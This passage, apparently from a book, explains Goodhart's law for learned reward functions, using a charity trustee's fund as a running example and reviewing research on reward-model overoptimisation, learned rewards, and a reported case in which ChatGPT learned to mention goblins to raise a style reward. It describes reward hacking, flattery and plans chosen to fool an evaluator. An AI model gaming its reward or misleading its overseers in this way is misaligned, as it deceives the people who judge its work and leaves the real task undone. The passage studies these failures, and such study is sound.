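where $v(a)$ is the true value, meaning how much good the option does, and $\varepsilon(a)$ is the error. The error is positive if the function overrates the option and negative if it underrates it. A grant application can score highly because it is good or because the function overrates it, and a machine that picks the highest score selects for both.

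### When half of a high score is error

Suppose true values and errors both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose also that they are independent, so an application's merit gives no clue to how far the function misjudges it. Value and error then contribute to the score in the same way, and on average each accounts for half of it. An application that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. With unequal variances, the expected true value is

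$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid u] = \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}\, u.$$

The table shows what the machine gets on average, with equal variances, when it picks the highest-scoring application.

| Applications searched | Score of the winner | True value of the winner | Highest true value available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 1.16 |
| 400 | 4.20 | 2.10 | 2.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

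A donor who believed the score of 6.88 would be disappointed, because half of it is error. Searching all million applications is still better, because the winner's true value is more than four times what it would have been if the machine had searched only five.

The result is worse if the function's scores are less reliable for some applications than for others. Suppose a familiar clinic scores 3 with an error variance of 0.25, and an unfamiliar project scores 4 with an error variance of 3. By the formula, the clinic's expected true value is 2.4 and the project's is only 1, but the machine funds the project because its score is higher. A wider search brings in more applications unlike any in the trustee's record. If the function makes larger errors on these applications, they will take up more and more of the top places as the search widens.

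El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study how closely the same sum of goal and error correlates with the goal among the options that score highest on it. They prove that when goal and error are independent and normally distributed, this correlation falls to zero as the selection narrows, but extremely slowly. With equal variances, it is 0.71 over all options, 0.30 among the top 1 per cent and about 0.19 among the top one in a million. The correlation is weak at the top because the highest scores lie close together while the true values behind them still vary widely. It can therefore be weak even when the true values rise, as they do in the table.

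### How often large errors occur

The normal distribution makes large errors very rare. A perfect application, with a true value of 1, needs an error of at least 4 to reach a score of 5, while a worthless one, with a true value of 0, needs an error of at least 5. The next table shows how many times more likely the perfect application is than the worthless one to reach a given score, for three kinds of error.

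| Score to reach | Normal (variance 1) | Exponential (mean 1) | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 15,000 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

Under the power law used here, the chance of an error above $x$ is $x^{-2.5}$ for $x \geq 1$. An error of 10 is then nearly as likely as an error of 9, so a score of 10 is only weak evidence of merit. If errors were normally distributed, an error of 10 would be so much rarer than an error of 9 that a score of 10 would be strong evidence of merit.

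A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the chance of exceeding $x$ eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Power laws have heavy tails, while normal and exponential distributions have light ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out several cases in which goal and error are independent:

- If the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the expected goal rises at first and then stays constant, however strict the selection.
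- If the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, the expected goal rises, then falls, and finally returns to the average over all options.
- If both follow power laws, the measure becomes an excellent guide at the top when the goal has the heavier tail. When the error's tail is heavier, goal and measure become negatively correlated there. In one example this happens only once selection is stricter than about one in four million.

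El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it a *strong* Goodhart's law when harder selection harms the goal and a *weak* one when it merely fails to help. Their results for power-law errors suggest that a high correlation between measure and goal offers little protection. Even if the correlation is 0.99 over all options, selecting fewer than the top 14 per cent may be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

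In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove more general results for a machine that picks at random among the options scoring above a threshold. They too assume that value and error are independent and that the average true value is finite. If the error's tail is heavy (in a slightly stronger sense than usual) and sufficiently heavier than the true value's, raising the threshold eventually brings the expected true value of the chosen option back to the average over all options. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without bound as the threshold rises.

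The trustee's fund could easily have heavy-tailed errors in its scores. Suppose the function scores each application by the number of children it helps per pound. If the estimated cost can come close to zero, the ratio has a power-law tail. An applicant who writes £10 instead of £100,000 multiplies the score by 10,000, and a machine that reads enough applications will find such an error.

It is also doubtful that the errors are independent of merit, since weak applicants have more reason to exaggerate. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of merit, so checking only the mean and variance would not reveal a problem. But the error has a heavier tail for worse options, and as selection becomes stricter, the expected value of the goal falls without limit.

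### Staying close to the reference policy

Kwa and colleagues prove that a penalty on KL divergence does not guarantee good results if scores under the reference policy have a heavy tail. In that case, an engineer can set the target average score as high and the allowed divergence as small as he likes, and some policy will still meet both requirements.

A policy can raise its average score while staying close to the reference policy by very occasionally choosing an option with an enormous score. Suppose scores under the reference policy exceed $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, which is one in a billion for $t = 1{,}000$. If a new policy raises that probability to 1 per cent and otherwise behaves as before, the average score rises by at least 10, with a divergence from the reference policy of about 0.15 nats. With $t$ at a million and the probability raised to one in 100,000, the average again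 rises by at least 10, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the enormous scores are due to error, the true value has hardly changed.

The trick fails when the tail is light. If scores exceed $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$, the same gain requires a divergence of nearly 10 nats, and moving to rarer and higher scores does not reduce it. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with a light tail, a small divergence allows only a small gain in score. If value and error are independent and both have light tails, and true value has no upper limit, the true value of the best policy grows without bound as the penalty weakens.

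The result for heavy tails shows that a bad policy exists, but training may not find it, and no such policy exists if the score has an upper limit. To see whether tails are heavy or light in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open-source *reward models*, networks trained on human judgments to score text. Scores for text written by a language model looked roughly normal. For random strings of tokens, one of the two models gave ambiguous results. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, though Kwa and colleagues note that the independence assumption probably fails in practice and that future reward models may have heavier tails.

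Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can find out in advance where optimisation will start to do harm. They reason that knowing the tail of the error would require the true goal as a formula, which would make a proxy unnecessary. They consider a strong Goodhart's law a plausible default for general-purpose AI and call for a limit on optimisation. Their claim that the point of harm can't be known in advance is persuasive for the trustee's fund, because sixty decisions provide almost no evidence about errors that occur once in a million options. Their case for a strong Goodhart's law as the default is weaker, because not knowing the tail is a reason for caution but isn't evidence that the tail is heavy, and the theorems behind the argument cover only particular families of distributions.

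### Three options are enough

A finite menu has a largest possible error, so strictly speaking it has no heavy tail. Harder optimisation can still backfire. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, shows this with three possible outputs of a language model. The same numbers could describe three plans for the trustee's fund:

| Plan | Reference probability | True value | Proxy score |
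|---|---|---|---|
| Solid | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Flashy | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy is 60 per cent true value and 40 per cent an irrelevant feature, on which the flashy plan gets the maximum score. Under the reference policy, the proxy looks like a good guide because its correlation with true value is 0.88. The tilted policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{\beta u(a)}$ and rescales. If the machine follows the tilted policy, the averages are as follows.

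| Inverse temperature $\beta$ | Chance of the flashy plan | Average proxy | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 10 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 50 | 10% | 0.622 | 0.850 |
| 200 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Limit | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At first the machine mostly drops the mediocre plan, and the true value rises to a peak of about 0.862 when $\beta$ is near 28. By then the mediocre plan has almost disappeared, so the proxy can rise further only if the machine replaces the solid plan with the flashy one. When $\beta$ is above about 121, the machine does worse than the reference policy.

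Errors matter most among the options with the highest scores. If the flashy plan had scored 0.61 instead of 0.64, the machine would have chosen the solid plan in the limit. The function could have overrated the mediocre plan by a further 0.13 without changing that result. An analyst who tests the function on typical choices under the reference policy will see the flashy plan only about once in fifty tries, and could easily miss the one error that matters in the limit.

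### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways a measure can fail under optimisation. These only partly match the four senses of optimising harder: having more options, searching the same options better, choosing less randomly, and acting in a new environment or with better information.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the effect shown in the table of applications. Selecting for a high score also selects for a positive error, so the chosen option is worth less than its score. More options, better search and less randomness increase the effect. Better information reduces it by making the errors smaller.

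*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when the relation between proxy and value holds over the ordinary range but fails at the extremes. In the trustee's record, more money for the clinic may always have meant more patients treated, because she never gave the clinic more than half the fund. If it received all £10 million, it would run out of doctors to hire. The machine can reach such options through a larger menu, or through better search of a menu that the trustee never fully explored. A new environment can also change the range over which the relation holds. If the reference policy occasionally picks an extreme option, reducing randomness is enough to cause the failure.

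In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy is correlated with the value but doesn't cause it, so raising the proxy doesn't raise the value. For example, well-run charities file long reports because good managers keep good records. If the machine's menu includes hiring professional report-writers, it can make every report longer without improving any charity. This form appears when the menu grows to include actions that change the measured feature directly. It can also appear when the environment changes, for instance if a new law requires every charity to file a long report.

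*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people with aims of their own, such as the charities that pad their reports to win money. The machine's rule creates the new environment in which they do this. Making the machine's choice less random worsens the problem, because a charity has more to gain from padding its report if the top score always wins than if it wins seven times in ten.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a program that changes its own environment by recommending content to a user whose tastes drift towards what he has already seen. The measure used to choose the program underestimates how fast those tastes drift. Over a wide range of candidate programs, the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.8. But after 100,000 draws, the program with the highest measure scores only 986 on the goal, while another scores 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe the simulation as suggestive rather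 than compelling evidence about real systems.

### Running into a wall

Optimisation can backfire even when the error is not random, such as when the proxy merely gives the wrong weight to things that matter. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain this geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies form a solid with flat sides. A reward function gives each coordinate a weight, so it corresponds to the direction in which reward rises fastest.

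The trustee's budget gives a simple two-dimensional version. Let $x$ and $y$ be the millions of pounds that go to the clinic and the literacy programme, with $x + y \le 10$. The true value is $2x + y$, but the analyst's function swaps the weights to give $x + 2y$. The machine starts at $(2, 2)$, with £6 million unspent, and always moves in the direction that raises the score fastest.

While money remains, the machine adds £2 to literacy for every £1 it adds to the clinic. This takes it to $(4, 6)$ and raises the true value from 6 to 14. Once the budget is spent, it can raise the score only by moving money from the clinic to literacy. It does this until it reaches $(0, 10)$, which raises the score from 16 to 20 but lowers the true value from 14 to 10.

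The angle between the proxy's direction and the true one is about 37 degrees. As long as this angle is below 90 degrees, the machine improves the true value until it reaches a limit such as the budget. It then moves along the limit, and the true value may keep rising or start to fall. Karwowski and colleagues show that the true value can fall only if the angle between it and the proxy is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to the limit, which is 18 degrees here. In a solid with many sides, the machine reaches one limit after another and the angle to the perpendicular shrinks along the way, so a fall becomes more likely as optimisation continues.

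Their early-stopping rule uses the same geometry. Suppose the analyst knows that the angle between proxy and true value is at most $\theta$. The machine should stop when

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin(\theta)\, \lVert R \rVert,$$

where $\lVert R \rVert$ is the length of the proxy's direction, in this example $\sqrt{5}$. With $\theta$ at 37 degrees, the threshold is about 1.34. The machine gains 2.24 per unit of distance while money remains and only 0.71 once it starts moving money between causes, so it stops at $(4, 6)$.

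The rule guarantees that the true value never falls along the path, whichever direction within the angle $\theta$ is the true one. It does not find the best division, $(10, 0)$, which has a true value of 20. It can also stop too early. For example, if the trustee cared only about literacy, the angle would be 27 degrees, within the same bound, and continuing to $(0, 10)$ would have raised the true value from 6 to 10.

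Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in thousands of small simulated environments with randomly chosen rewards. The true reward eventually dropped in 19.3 per cent of experiments without the rule and in none with it, but stopping early lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type of environment. If the true angle $\theta$ is larger than the analyst believes, the guarantee no longer holds, and the machine may do as much harm as it would without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgments, which here means asking the trustee to evaluate some of the machine's policies.

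### Plans chosen to impress

A planner that searches for high scores can exploit a learned function without any intention to deceive. Someone attacking an image classifier looks for an input that makes the network give a high score to the wrong answer. A planner looks only for a high score, but it will find the same kind of input if the highest scores belong to mistakes. Kwa and colleagues searched for high-scoring text with a variant of a method used to get round language models' safeguards. But the text they found was so improbable under the language model that including it even 1 per cent of the time would have required a divergence of about 13 nats from the model, for almost no gain in average score.

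Many small errors can be as dangerous as one large one. Suppose a plan has a thousand features that make no difference to its value, such as its wording and layout, and each can take one of two forms. The function mistakenly adds 0.01 for one form and subtracts 0.01 for the other. If someone writes plans without knowing this, the errors mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.3 in either direction. A planner that searches for the highest score will set all thousand features to the favoured form and gain 10 points.

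A human evaluator has the same weakness. In the essay *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argues against building an agent that aims to find plans an evaluator rates highly. For such an agent, a plan that fools the evaluator is as good as one that deserves its rating, and a more capable agent is better at finding both kinds. Turner compares a child who wants to work hard with one who wants to do whatever his mother would judge to be hard work. The two may behave alike while young, but as the second child grows cleverer, he has a reason to look for ways to mislead her.

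The trustee may judge the plans she normally sees very well, but still judge poorly when plans are selected because she would rate them highly. Suppose she would mistakenly give top marks to one bad plan in ten thousand, and only one plan in a million deserves them. If her staff show her a hundred plans a year, she will make this mistake about once a century. But if a machine searches a million plans for those she would rate highest, it will find about a hundred bad plans and one good one, even though her judgment is no worse than before.

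This is a serious problem for Christiano's approval-directed agent, which picks the action its overseer would rate highest after long consideration. The machine maximises a prediction of what the trustee would say after some real procedure, such as an afternoon with the files, and a plan can mislead her during that afternoon. One reply is that the endorsement test is about what she would approve of if she were *fully informed*, and nobody can fool a person who knows everything relevant. That is a good defence of the test as a definition, but the machine is not maximising her fully informed approval.

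A more practical reply is to strengthen the evaluator along with the planner. The trustee could have accountants, more time, and a second machine that she rewards for finding faults in the first one's proposals. Checking a plan is often easier than devising one, and she doesn't need to judge every conceivable plan correctly, only those the planner can find. Whether this works depends on how quickly the planner improves compared with her help. Limiting the planner to plans similar to those people propose also helps, although this gives up some of the benefit of searching.

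Turner would prefer an agent that aims at the result itself. If a machine's goal is for children to learn to read, it has no reason to choose a plan that only persuades the trustee that they will learn, because it expects that plan to teach nobody. Critics can answer that the machine still has to predict which plans will teach children to read, and its predictions have errors too. If it searches a million plans for the one with the highest predicted result, it may choose one that it overrates, just as it would otherwise have chosen one that the trustee overrated.

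Turner responds that an agent can care about a result without searching every plan for the one it would rate highest. People seldom choose that way. The trustee thinks of a few approaches that seem likely to help and improves the best of them. If she knows that charming applicants cloud her judgment, she declines to dine with them, because she cares about the children and expects to choose worse afterwards. A machine could similarly avoid searches likely to turn up plans it would mistakenly rate highly. It would need some idea of where its judgment is unreliable, and it would have to give up choosing the highest-rated plan from everything it can imagine.

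## What experiments show when learned functions are optimised hard

How soon harder search does harm depends on the errors in the fitted function, and their size can't be worked out from theory. Measuring them requires optimising a learned function and then checking how good the chosen options really are. For the trustee, this would mean grading thousands of proposals, many of them bizarre. Researchers who train language models face the same grading burden, and most of their measurements use a substitute for the human judge.

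### A network in place of the judge

The method comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold* model, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as better. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Each smaller model is a proxy for the gold model, and the researchers can check the gold score of any response the proxy scores highly.

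They optimised the proxies in two ways. In *best-of-n*, a language model writes $n$ responses and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence from the original model is then $\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$, which is 5.9 nats for a thousand responses. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the language model itself, in many small steps, so that it writes higher-scoring responses. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, and the gold score set to zero at the start, the gold scores followed two formulas:

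$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score climbs at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon it starts to fall. The second formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

| Method | Peak at $d$ equal to | Gold score at the peak | Back to the starting score |
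|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-$n$ | $\alpha / 2\beta$ | $\alpha^2 / 4\beta$ | at 4 times the peak's KL divergence |
| Reinforcement learning | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ | at 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence |

If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2 for best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 responses, and returns to its starting level at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion. Best-of-$n$ would therefore need an impractical number of responses long before it lost all its gains. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, because its KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

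Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their gold scores held up better under heavy optimisation. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the results substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times made no difference. The trustee's sixty menus of five options contain only 240 comparisons, four from each. That could be enough to learn something with a short formula in a few known quantities, but probably not with a network that reads whole applications.

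Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to achieve the same improvement, so 6 nats represents much less optimisation in reinforcement learning than in best-of-$n$. The two methods looked more alike at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. Penalising KL divergence had no more effect on the gold score than stopping the training early, but they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

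They also compared language models of two sizes. The larger model started with better responses and gained less from optimisation, but both models' gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. If that holds more widely, an analyst who starts from a better imitation of the trustee does not have to stop optimising sooner.

Gao and colleagues explain the curves using Manheim and Garrabrant's forms of Goodhart's law. Since independent, normally distributed errors can only slow the climb, they attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart, as the responses move away from those the proxy was trained on. In other experiments, they had seen optimised models write very long answers where people wanted short ones. They did not separate the causes experimentally, so this explanation of the fall is an interpretation, and heavy-tailed errors could also produce a fall.

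### What more judgments buy

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply a formula for the effect of data, which the earlier experiments had left unclear. Suppose $M$ comparisons go into training the proxy, and the policy may move at most $K$ nats from the reference policy. The attainable gain in true value then grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}.$$

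If $K$ is smaller than $\ln M$, the policy isn't using everything that could be learned from the comparisons. If $\ln M$ is smaller, moving further from the reference policy brings no more benefit.

They derive this in a simplified world. Each possible response has a true value drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of the responses available. The reference policy chooses without knowing the values, so it gets the average. Aouad and colleagues prove that no policy based on the comparisons can beat it by more than

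$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The proof bounds the gain in two ways, the first of which uses the divergence. A policy improves on the reference by moving probability towards good responses, and very good responses are rare under a normal distribution. A standard inequality limits the gain to $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive number $t$. This limit is tightest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

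The second bound comes from the data. The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ are available for a typical prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. At best, the policy picks the top response among those $2pM$, and the maximum of that many normal draws averages at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2pM)}$ above the mean.

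When $K$ and $M$ are large, a simple procedure achieves a gain of at least about 70 per cent of this upper bound. It compares every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses once, which takes no more than $M$ comparisons and ranks all the responses. For each prompt, it then draws about $e^K$ of the available responses at random and chooses the highest-ranked. If the labels are noisy, ranking responses by the share of comparisons they win works almost as well, given enough comparisons.

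Logarithms grow slowly, so extra judgments buy little. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500, but if we ignore constants and the overlap between prompts, it multiplies the gain by only

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 300{,}000}{\ln 600}} = \sqrt{\frac{12.61}{6.40}} \approx 1.40.$$

Doubling the gain would take $600^4$ comparisons, or about 130 billion. By the same rough formula, an analyst who wanted a gain 40 per cent larger than the trustee's 240 comparisons allow would need about 46,000 comparisons. At her present rate, the trustee would take 2,300 years to supply them.

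The trustee's case is not quite that hopeless, because the proof assumes that knowing the value of one option gives no information about the value of another. Under that assumption, learning that she favours one rural clinic is no evidence about an almost identical clinic in the next valley. An analyst who knows which options are similar can do better.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them to make 300,000 comparisons. They trained each proxy on between 600 comparisons and the full set. They then optimised it on 128 new prompts by choosing the response it scored highest out of up to 8,192 for each prompt, and recorded the highest average gold score reached. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, they compared four curves, each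 with two fitted numbers. An $R^2$ of 1 is a perfect fit.

| Gain grows in a straight line with | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\ln M}$ | 0.992 |
| $\ln M$ | 0.990 |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 0.803 |
| $M$ | 0.571 |

The results were similar for the larger proxies, for the tilted policy instead of best-of-$n$, and for noisy labels, a third of which differed from the noiseless ones. Across all ten combinations, the $R^2$ for $\sqrt{\ln M}$ was between 0.947 and 0.992. The experiments therefore rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. They are much weaker evidence for $\sqrt{\ln M}$ over $\ln M$. Statistical tests favoured $\sqrt{\ln M}$ for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, but $\ln M$ fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. Each fitted curve includes a constant, so the measured gain need not rise by exactly 40 per cent when the data grow 500-fold.

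The close fit is surprising, because the experiment breaks the proof's assumptions. The test prompts were new, so the comparisons covered none of the responses the proxies had to score. Everything the proxies got right came from generalising, which the proof represents only through the fraction $p$. The gold scores also weren't normally distributed. On all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined closely, the scores had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones.

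The theorem also doesn't explain why gold scores fall. In the procedure behind it, the proxy is the best possible estimate of each response's value given the comparisons, so a policy's average proxy score equals its expected true value. Allowing more divergence while maximising the proxy may then fail to raise expected true value, but it can't lower it. The falls that Gao and colleagues measured must come from proxies that are worse than the best estimate, for instance because they are too confident about unfamiliar responses.

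Finally, the recorded gain is the highest point on a curve that can only be plotted with the gold scores. The trustee's analyst would have only the proxy scores, which typically keep rising after that peak, and would have to guess where to stop.

### Training a fresh agent on the same function

In both studies, optimisation started from a competent language model, and the proxies were trained on responses like that model's. An analyst who has a new machine maximise the trustee's function may have neither advantage.

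McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this with simulated tasks. Usually, an agent and a reward model are trained together. The agent acts, a judge compares short clips of its behaviour, the reward model learns from the comparisons, and the agent trains on the updated reward. They froze the finished reward model and used it to train a second agent from scratch. If the reward model had captured the task, the second agent should have done about as well as the first.

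In a task where a simulated robot has to run, the second agent often did much worse than the first. Giving the first agent more training between rounds of comparison improved its performance but harmed the second agent's, although the number of comparisons stayed the same. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a well-trained first agent produces mostly good clips, so the reward model learns to rank good running against slightly better running. The clips include few examples of the transition from bad to good running, where a beginner needs guidance.

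The trustee's record has the same gap. Her staff put only sensible divisions on her menus, so her choices only distinguish good divisions from slightly better ones. The record doesn't show that closing the clinic would be a disaster, because nobody ever suggested it. That omission may never matter if a machine starts from last year's split, but it does matter if the machine starts from random divisions.

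A second task shows how an agent can end up pursuing a reward model's errors. The agent moves around a grid with two rooms and earns reward by staying in the inner one. The first agent seldom left that room, so the reward model had little evidence about the outer one and sometimes gave squares there high scores at random. Some of the second agents did better than the first, but almost as many did much worse, and some earned almost nothing. Averaging five reward models, one way to handle uncertainty, prevented these failures. In an even simpler grid, extra training of the first agent did no noticeable harm to the second.

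A learned reward function can also produce good behaviour in a new environment by luck, so good behaviour in one such environment is weak evidence that the function is right. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes reward models trained on an expert's behaviour in small grid worlds. When the researchers added a second goal, the model's scores were badly distorted, yet an agent trained on them still behaved well. If the addition was instead an object that destroys goals, the same kind of model would lead the agent straight to the object, and the agent would earn nothing.

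Later work repairs the function while agents optimise it. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start from a hand-written reward. In one of their examples, a traffic controller rewarded for raising the average speed of cars could learn to block the slip roads so that nobody joins the motorway. Their method trains a policy on the hand-written reward and asks a judge to compare its behaviour with that of a safe reference policy. It learns a correction from the answers, which mainly lowers the reward for whatever the original function overrated. It then trains a new policy on the corrected reward and repeats the process.

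On a set of tasks known for such failures, this method matched or beat learning a reward from scratch, and needed substantially fewer comparisons to perform well. The judgments were simulated, so the judge's only errors were random noise. The method works because optimising the function exposes its worst errors to the judge. To use it, the trustee would look at the machine's most extreme proposals each year and say which were worse than last year's split. She would have to stay involved, whereas the original plan was to fit a function once and let the machine maximise it.

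### Machines that beat their demonstrators

Some systems that optimise a learned function have also outperformed the people or programs they learned from. In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) taught a model helicopter to fly flips, rolls and other stunts from recordings of an expert pilot, and report that it flew as well as the pilot and often better. The group's earlier paper, *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (2006), used a pilot's flights to help find both a model of the helicopter and a reward function.

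The pilot attempted each stunt about ten times, and the researchers kept roughly the best five attempts. Each was flawed in a different way. A program treated each attempt as a noisy copy of the single path the pilot had meant to fly, allowing for differences in speed. It looked for an intended path that was consistent with the physics, because the helicopter might be physically unable to fly a plain average of the attempts. The reward penalised any departure from this path, and a controller kept the helicopter as close to it as possible. If the flight was unsatisfactory, the researchers used the new data to improve their model of the helicopter and tried again.

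In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) tested a method called T-REX on eight Atari video games. For most of the games, they recorded twelve playthroughs by a partly trained program at different stages of its training and ranked them from worst to best. They hid the on-screen score and trained a network to give higher total reward to the better playthroughs. A ranking contains information that plain demonstrations lack; for example, it rules out a reward function that values everything equally. A new agent then learned to play by maximising the network's reward.

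| Game | Best demonstration | Agent trained on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 |

The agent beat the best demonstration in seven games, but these results slightly overstate how well the method performs because each figure is the best of three training runs. The method also tolerated mistakes in the ranking. When paid workers ranked the recordings by eye, they put 63 to 88 per cent of pairs in the right order, depending on the game, and the agent still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

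Some of the successes did not depend much on an accurate reward. In Q*bert, the learned reward was inaccurate for games better than the demonstrations, but the agent scored points by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge, a trick absent from all the demonstrations. In Pong, the network learned to give higher rewards to long games that neither side won decisively. In Hero, the learned reward led the agent to score nothing. Brown and colleagues suspect that the reward extrapolated badly in Hero, which is also a more complex game.

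In both the helicopter work and T-REX, the demonstrators fell short in execution, but their attempts varied in a way that revealed what they were trying to do. The pilot's errors differed from flight to flight, so several flights together indicated the path he intended. The Atari recordings ranged from bad to less bad, so a network could pick out what improved across them. If the demonstrators had made the same mistake every time, both systems would have learned it.

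Second, the researchers could check the result against something other than the learned function, by watching the helicopter fly or reading the true game score. Without that score, nothing in the training would have distinguished the agent that scored 0 in Hero from the one that scored 32,345.8 in Q*bert, since both were maximising a learned reward.

But the two reward functions behave very differently when optimised harder. The helicopter's reward is highest on the intended path, which lies close to what the pilot actually flew. A perfect optimiser would fly that path exactly and could gain nothing more. T-REX's reward keeps rising past the best demonstration, in whatever direction the network has learned to score higher, which is how it multiplied the game score by forty in one game and reduced it to zero in another.

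An analyst could borrow from both. He could ask the trustee to rank her sixty decisions by how well they turned out. She may now regret some of them, so her ranking would contain information that her choices don't. A function fitted to the ranking would give less weight to the budgets she misread. If he then scored new divisions by how closely they matched the pattern of her best decisions, the machine would make decisions like those more reliably. If he instead let the score rise without limit in the direction from her worst decisions to her best, he would be relying on the kind of extrapolation that worked in Q*bert and failed in Hero.

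### A reward for a wise and playful mentor

Language models trained against learned judgments show the same kinds of error at a much larger scale. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) list long-windedness and flattery among the most common in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They argue that reducing many human standards to a single score leaves only the features that are easy to detect, such as length and a confident tone, and that a policy can produce more of these more easily than it can improve its answers.

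OpenAI documented in 2026 that the word "goblin" appeared 175 per cent more often in ChatGPT's answers after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that OpenAI traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality. This personality produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the uses of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per response as in other responses. According to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT’s goblin problem*, the personality's instructions described a "playful and wise AI mentor" who loves truth and critical thinking.

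OpenAI had trained the personality with a reward meant to pick out answers in this style. When it audited the reward, it compared answers to the same problem with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, answers with these words tended to score higher. It is unclear from press accounts whether a trained network or some other grader produced the scores. In either case, the reward was a proxy for a judgment about style, and the model learned to mention creatures as an easy way to raise its score.

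The habit then spread to settings where nobody had rewarded it. Eastern Eye's *What caused ChatGPT to start using goblin references in its responses?* reports that as mentions of goblins increased under the Nerdy instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI attributes this to later training, which can reuse a model's earlier answers and so reinforce their quirks. It withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* explains that training of GPT-5.5 had begun by then, so OpenAI had to give its coding tool a written instruction not to mention goblins.

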